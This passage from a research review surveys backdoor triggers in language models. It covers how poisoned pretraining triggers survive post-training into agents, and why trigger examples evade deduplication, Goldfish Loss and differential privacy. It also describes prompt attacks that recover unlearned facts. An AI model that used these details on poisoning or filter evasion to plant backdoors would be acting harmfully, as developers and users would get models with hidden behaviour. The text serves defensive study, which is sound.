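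*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the distinction between detector and output to search for unknown triggers. It compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, and treats the matrices that take input from the residual stream separately from those that add output to it. A gradient step changes an input matrix by a sum of terms, each proportional to a vector that was in the stream during training. If the trigger determined the right answer, vectors that represent it should dominate the change. The method therefore checks which tokens in the vocabulary match the changed directions in the early layers, where the stream still mostly represents the current token. Changes to the output matrices indicate the behaviour instead.

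### One model family, one behaviour

The same five researchers wrote all three Gaperon studies, and all the models come from one family with similar training data. Kulumba's stage-by-stage account covers one trigger in one model, because the German trigger's results were too noisy to interpret. Antoun's group could not train reliable autoencoders for the 24-billion-parameter model. Gaperon also trained on far more trigger examples than Souly's models needed, and nobody has checked whether a backdoor learned from 250 examples has the same stages.

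Switching languages is also the behaviour most likely to use mechanisms the model already has. Gaperon could already write French, and ordinary text had taught it to keep its output in the language of its context, so a trigger only needs to change which language it uses. Complying with a harmful request may be similar, since the model can usually write the answer but has learned to refuse. If the model has no other reason to learn a behaviour, such as an unusual sequence of actions, it might have to learn the output stage from the trigger examples too.

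All three studies examined finished models, and none compared Gaperon with a version trained without the triggers. So they can show that the trigger and ordinary French share some heads, but not which weights the trigger examples changed or in what order. The detector might form first and connect to the language heads later, or the two might develop together, as in the two-weight example where each weight's growth depends on the other. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the patching tests on checkpoints saved between the first and last trigger examples.

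## How long does an imprinted trigger last, and what prevents or removes it?

A trigger that works at the end of one training stage may stop working after the next. Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually put it through post-training, which usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. If these stages contain no trigger examples, the link between trigger and behaviour may fade, as the memory of a passage does when it isn't repeated. In some experiments, fewer than a hundred well-chosen examples disabled most of a backdoor, but in another, a backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training almost unchanged.

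### Fading under clean training

Souly and colleagues trained three versions of Pythia 6.9B on the language-switching trigger, varying how often batches contained trigger examples and how many each of those batches held. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued training each version on clean text for at least 1,700 updates. The trigger's success rate fell in all three versions, but at different speeds. One version declined faster than another at first but had the higher success rate of the two after 3,000 updates.

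Souly and colleagues had only three cases, so they did not try to say which mixture makes a trigger last. Part of the explanation may be that models with success rates near 100% can still differ in how strongly they have learned the link. In the one-weight model, a score of 5 gives the target behaviour a probability of 99.3%, and a score of 10 gives 99.995%. A few hundred test prompts would be too few to distinguish the two. If clean training then lowers both scores by 5, the first backdoor works half the time and the second still works 99.3% of the time.

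That does not explain why two curves would cross, but they could if a backdoor depends on several weights that fade at different speeds. In an invented example, half of one backdoor's strength fades with a time constant of 100 updates and the other half with one of 10,000, while all of a second backdoor's strength fades with a time constant of 2,000. After 500 updates, the first has 48% of its strength left and the second has 78%. After 3,000, the first has 37% and the second has 22%. Nobody has measured such components in Pythia.

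In a further test, Souly and colleagues took the Pythia checkpoint from update 142,000 of 143,000, trained it on five batches containing only trigger examples, and then trained it on clean text for the rest of the schedule. The success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates. On such a curve, a 10-point drop between the 10th and 100th updates is followed by another 10-point drop between the 100th and 1,000th. Most of the decline therefore comes early, and what remains can last a long time. However, the learning rate was at its lowest at this point, so each clean update could erase very little. A trigger learned early in pretraining would be followed by many more updates, and larger ones.

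Longer clean training can remove a trigger almost completely. When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned first on the trigger examples and then on 100,000 ordinary instructions with no trigger or harmful requests, the trigger's success rate fell close to zero. This happened regardless of how many trigger examples the model had trained on.

Training that directly opposes the target behaviour works much faster. Souly and colleagues used answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour. They wrote a small dataset, without the trigger, in which users ask questions in German and the assistant replies in English. In two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had learned to answer in German after a trigger, 100 of these examples cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions.

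This result makes sense if a trigger relies on an output mechanism that the model also uses for ordinary German. Training that weakens the general tendency to answer in German would then weaken the backdoor too, even though it never included the trigger. The result also means that a developer could suppress a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but would have to guess the target behaviour.

### From pretraining to a finished agent

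Souly and colleagues describe two papers from 2024 with mixed results on whether post-training removes a trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Yiming Zhang and colleagues put trigger examples into the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. A trigger that made the models produce gibberish survived supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but one that made them comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Post-training teaches models to refuse such requests, which may explain the difference.

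*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, found that triggers in a model from Anthropic's Claude family survived standard safety training. They lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective method against them, especially in smaller models. Hubinger's group had added the triggers by fine-tuning, so the result did not show whether a trigger learned in pretraining would last as well in a large model.

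In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed triggers from pretraining to a finished AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% belonged to trigger examples. All then went through the same clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The target behaviour was one fixed output.

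The researchers used two kinds of trigger in separate models. One was a string of unusual characters that does not occur in ordinary text. The other was a kind of file path that could appear in a user's normal work. They ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted a prompt as a success if the target output appeared at least once.

| Parameters | Ordinary-looking trigger | Rare string |
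|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents produced the target output in at most 0.06% of single attempts, and models trained without trigger examples never produced it. The backdoored models scored about the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

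Success within 32 attempts is an easier standard than the single-attempt rates in other trigger experiments. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, then:

success within 32 attempts = 1 − (1 − p)³²

A 92.7% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts gives a single-attempt rate, p, of 7.9%, and a 10.5% chance gives 0.35%. Because some prompts are more susceptible than others, these are the lowest average single-attempt rates that fit the results, and the true averages could be much higher. Hu and colleagues argue that the 32-attempt measure suits an agent that many people use, because someone exploiting the trigger needs only one success.

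Preference training and reinforcement learning hardly weakened the triggers that remained after supervised fine-tuning. In the largest model, the ordinary-looking trigger had a success rate of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rates for the rare string were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. It is unclear how much supervised fine-tuning itself erased, because there is no usable earlier rate for comparison. Success was low straight after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests.

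Every model trained on the same amount of clean text and the same trigger examples, so differences in data do not explain the rise with model size. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. Larger models might also have learned the association more firmly before post-training, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. With a less effective form of trigger example, the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 3.2% for the ordinary-looking trigger and 0.0% for the rare string, so persistence depends heavily on the form of the examples as well as on model size.

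At 0.1% of the data, there were about 500,000 trigger examples, far more than the few hundred that taught Souly's models to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also trained 4-billion-parameter models with fewer trigger examples. With 2,500, or 0.0005% of the data, the finished agent produced the target output within 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and on none when the trigger was absent. A model trained with 20 times as many examples did so on only 0.8%.

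That reversal is probably due to chance differences between runs, since each of these lower rates was tested in only one training run. Even at 0.1%, the reference run scored 20.0%, almost twice the three-run average of 10.5%. So 2,500 examples can leave a weak trace that post-training does not remove. Although a near-constant number of examples is enough to teach a model to produce gibberish, a lasting backdoor in an agent may need a different number.

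### Does rarity make a trigger strong?

In the largest model, the file path succeeded on almost nine times as many prompts as the rare string. The rare string should have been easy to learn and should have outlasted the file path, because clean text seldom changes the weights that respond to a rare string.

The two triggers differed in where they appeared as well as in rarity, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rarity. The file path was part of the user's request. The rare string sat in a block of pasted text, such as a log or a chat message, next to an unrelated task. Inserting the string at a random position in the prompt instead gave 12.5%, so the block itself made little difference. But the string was still unrelated to the task, and the agent's post-training strongly favoured doing the task and ignoring the string.

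The file path trigger was also a family of strings. The success rate was 92.0% for paths that had never appeared in training and 92.2% for those that had, so the model had learned the general pattern. A pattern shared by many strings may give the model more ways to recognise the trigger than a single fixed string does. The model may also already have learned to represent ordinary names well from clean text, in which case training would need to build less of the detector.

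An ordinary-looking trigger can still be rare in the training data. File paths of this particular kind, for example, are probably scarce on the web. A clean example contradicts a trigger only if it contains the trigger and normal behaviour follows. Even if there were 5,000 such examples against 500,000 trigger examples, the model could learn to give the target behaviour a probability of 99%. The lack of contradicting examples therefore protects a trigger from interference, and using odd characters is only one way to ensure that.

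Rarity helps explain why a model can learn a trigger from a small share of its data. But a rare trigger may not override the rest of the prompt once the model has become an agent, and Hu's results show that a trigger can last without looking rare.

### Removing duplicates

The simplest way to reduce memorisation is to remove repeated text before training. In this process, called deduplication, developers compare documents and keep one from each group of identical or nearly identical ones. In the *Hubble* experiments, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens began to recite Wikipedia passages when its training data contained 16 copies of them, so removing 15 of those copies should have prevented the recitation. Deduplication works less well when a passage is also quoted in documents that are otherwise different.

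Trigger examples may escape deduplication because they do not have to resemble each other. In Souly's gibberish experiment, any two examples had little in common except the trigger, which was a tiny part of each, so a program that looks for documents with mostly the same text would keep both. But deduplication would have removed half of the trigger examples in the Apertus training data, which contained two exact copies of each of its 50 trigger conversations.

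Searching for short strings that recur in unrelated documents would catch more trigger examples, but it would also flag names, slogans and technical terms. A filter that removed 90% of 2,500 trigger examples would still leave 250, enough for Souly's models to learn the gibberish trigger. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that filters would need to find nearly every example, and an ordinary-looking trigger is hard to search for. Neither group tried to filter out the trigger examples it had inserted into the training data, so the evidence for deduplication comes from passages, and its weakness against triggers is an inference.

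### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Goldfish Loss, which Apertus used, makes repeated text harder for the model to recite but does not remove it. It leaves 2% of tokens out of the loss, choosing them with a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number. It hashes the 50 tokens before each position, so it leaves out the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage.

A 500-token continuation has about ten gaps. If the model guesses each missing token correctly half the time from its general knowledge of language, it gets all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. A wrong guess changes the context for the tokens that follow, which can stop the model from reproducing the rest of the stored text.

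The original paper, *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024), tested the method on a few samples repeated over many epochs and in a more realistic training run. Hernández-Cano and colleagues then applied it to Apertus at full scale. They inserted book passages into the pretraining data between 1 and 128 times and prompted the finished models with up to 5,000 tokens of each passage. Their main measure, Rouge-L, is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both the output and the original, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the original. Even unrelated texts score above zero because they share common words.

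The scores for the 70-billion-parameter model barely changed with repetition:

| Times in training | Rouge-L, greedy decoding | Rouge-L, sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.178 |
| 16 | 0.184 | 0.177 |
| 64 | 0.184 | 0.179 |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 |

The longest unbroken match rose from about 5 tokens out of 500 to between 6 and 7. With greedy decoding, the model often got stuck in repetitive loops, which would lower the score even if it had stored the passage. Sampling largely avoided the loops and gave the same result, so the loops alone do not explain the low scores.

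No version of Apertus was trained with an ordinary loss, but *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares ordinary loss with Goldfish Loss on smaller models. After 128 exposures, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most test passages, while models trained with Goldfish Loss stayed below 0.4. Leaving tokens out of the loss did not noticeably harm performance on other tasks.

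The method fails when the training data contains near-copies of a text. Of 10,672 passages tested in Apertus, 22 scored at least 0.7, and all 22 came from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These texts appear all over the web with different line breaks and spacing. Changing a single token in the preceding 50 produces a different hash, so each version has its gaps in different places and the model can learn from one version what another leaves out. If the gaps in two versions are independent, only about one token in 2,500 is missing from both.

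For the same reason, Goldfish Loss should not stop a model from learning a trigger from varied examples. The text before the trigger differs each time, so different tokens are left out of the loss. The first token of the target behaviour would still count towards the loss in about 245 of 250 trigger examples. The successful results for Goldfish Loss all concern passages. Apertus combined Goldfish Loss with a trigger, but the trigger failed under several unfavourable conditions at once, so its failure does not show whether Goldfish Loss works against triggers.

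### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, which caps every example's gradient and adds random noise, limits the effect of any single training example, whatever it contains. For any set of possible outcomes, such as all the trained models that respond to a certain trigger, the guarantee has this form:

Pr[outcome, trained with the example] ≤ e^ε × Pr[outcome, trained without it]

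A larger ε (epsilon) means a weaker guarantee, and an ε of 0 means that the example makes no difference. Practical versions also add a small term to the right-hand side to allow for a slight chance of failure. The limit applies in the other direction too, so removing the example cannot change the result much.

For a group of k examples, the factor becomes e^(kε). Suppose ε is 1 and a model trained without trigger examples has a one-in-a-million chance of responding to a made-up string. With one trigger example, the chance is at most 2.7 in a million. With ten, the limit is 2.2%. With 250, the formula gives a number far greater than 1, so it sets no limit. Keeping the limit at 2.2% for 250 examples would require an ε of 0.04, and a smaller ε generally requires more noise and lowers accuracy.

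Even when the guarantee no longer applies, the model may not learn the trigger. As a rough calculation, if each trigger example falls in a different batch, k examples can push the weights in a shared direction by at most k caps in total. If the noise in each update is about one cap in size, it adds up to about √T caps in that direction over T updates, because random steps partly cancel. Over 10,000 updates, that is about 100 caps, enough to hide the effect of one example, but 250 examples pushing the same way could stand out clearly.

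Protection can still extend beyond a single example. In the fine-tuning audit by Noor, Lyu and Jiang, it held even for canaries with 50 copies. The same noise might not stop a trigger, because a model must produce many correct tokens in a row to reveal an email address or phone number but may need only a slight push towards a behaviour it already knows.

### Steering a model away from recitation

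A developer who finds memorised text in a finished model can try to block it while the model runs. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, do this by changing the model's activations only where it seems to be reproducing memorised text. They find those points with a token-by-token version of the compression measure, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for a token to that of a reference model. The reference model has learned the subject but has had less exposure to the passages.

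In the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models easily predict "is", so the signal there is near zero. Only the model that has memorised the number predicts the digits confidently, so the signal there is high. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the 10% of positions with the strongest signal accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive signal. Changing the activations at every position would therefore disturb many predictions that have little to do with recitation.

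The method uses the signal in advance to calculate pairs of directions in one layer's activations. One direction in each pair, u, detects likely recitation, and the other, v, corrects it. For a single pair, the change to an activation vector h is:

if the size of u · h exceeds a threshold: new h = h − β × (u · h) × v

otherwise: new h = h

With a threshold of 2 and a strength β of 0.5, the method subtracts 1.5 times v when the reading is 3 and changes nothing when the reading is 1. Once the directions are known, the reference model is no longer needed. Zhang and colleagues report that the method suppressed recitation about as well as strong alternatives and, in several settings, did less harm to other abilities. It took 10 to 100 times less computing than methods that optimise the model against the memorised text.

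The weights do not change, so the passage remains in the model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the correction. The tests covered memorised passages. The closest equivalent for triggers is the ablation of single features in Gaperon, which in the best cases stopped most language switching but required the researchers to know the trigger. The signal should also be weaker for a trigger than for a passage. It would probably be high where the model switches to French, but after that a reference model would predict the text about as well as the model itself.

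### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. Retraining from scratch without the data would achieve this, but it takes a lot of compute, so most methods train the existing model to avoid the unwanted answers or disrupt its internal response to the subject of that data.

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested whether models made to forget something really do forget it (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, 2026). They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on invented facts about 200 fictional authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of those authors, who were covered by 40 questions. On a standard measure, several of the resulting models behaved much like one that had never been trained on the two authors.

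The researchers then had a second language model write prompts to draw out the missing facts, revising any prompts that failed. The prompts used eight approaches, including role play, claims of authority and half-finished sentences. They recovered information in 72.8% to 84.3% of responses, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. Asking the same questions plainly in seven other languages recovered it in 2.95%.

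These rates rest on a lenient definition of a successful attack. An AI judge scored how much of the answer each response revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success, so a partial answer could be enough. A human checked ten responses and agreed with the judge on seven. One of the eight approaches was multiple choice, which may show the model the right answer. Even so, the models differed little before and after unlearning, which is hard to explain if unlearning had erased the facts.

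*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar weakness in five methods. In most of the models tested, facts were easier to recover through questions that required several steps of reasoning than through direct ones. Unlearning seems to have blocked the usual route to a fact but not others.

In November 2026, Anthropic tested 23 unlearned models on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some models did little better than guessing when they had to pick a letter. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct one first on most of the questions they had known before. In a few models with about 460,000 neurons each, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

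Some of the methods seemed to work by installing something like a trigger. Text about cybersecurity set off a disturbance in the model's internal calculations, and the model lost the answer. For two methods, removing a single direction of that disturbance raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Other methods left the calculations intact until near the output and suppressed the answer there.

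Unlearning may sometimes remove information from a model. In a 2024 test, also described in the Chinese report, researchers retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on others that the models could not have inferred. But *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a forum post by the same researchers, reports an error in one of their datasets, which paired random names with birthdays. After they corrected it, retraining no longer recovered the birthdays. An arbitrary pairing added by fine-tuning may be easier to erase than knowledge that is connected to much else in the model. A planted trigger is also an arbitrary pairing, so unlearning might work better on triggers than the results on general knowledge suggest.

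Recovery tests can also overstate how much knowledge a model retains. Another forum post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, found that fine-tuning on unrelated mathematics problems raised the scores of five of six unlearned models on questions about the forgotten subject. Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine on inspection. The rest came with contradictory reasoning or broken text.

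TRAILS's *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory* describes a more promising method, which uses checkpoints saved during training to estimate how the unwanted data changed the weights, then subtracts that change from the final model. It removed fictional biographies and copyrighted books while preserving the model's other abilities, even with checkpoints from very early in training.

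All these unlearning experiments used facts or passages, and each began with a list of what to forget. The developer of a backdoored model usually has no such list, since the trigger examples are hidden in the training data and the model behaves normally without the trigger. For agents, Hu and colleagues therefore recommend controls that work whatever the trigger is, such as running the agent in an isolated environment, limiting its permissions and checking risky commands before they run.
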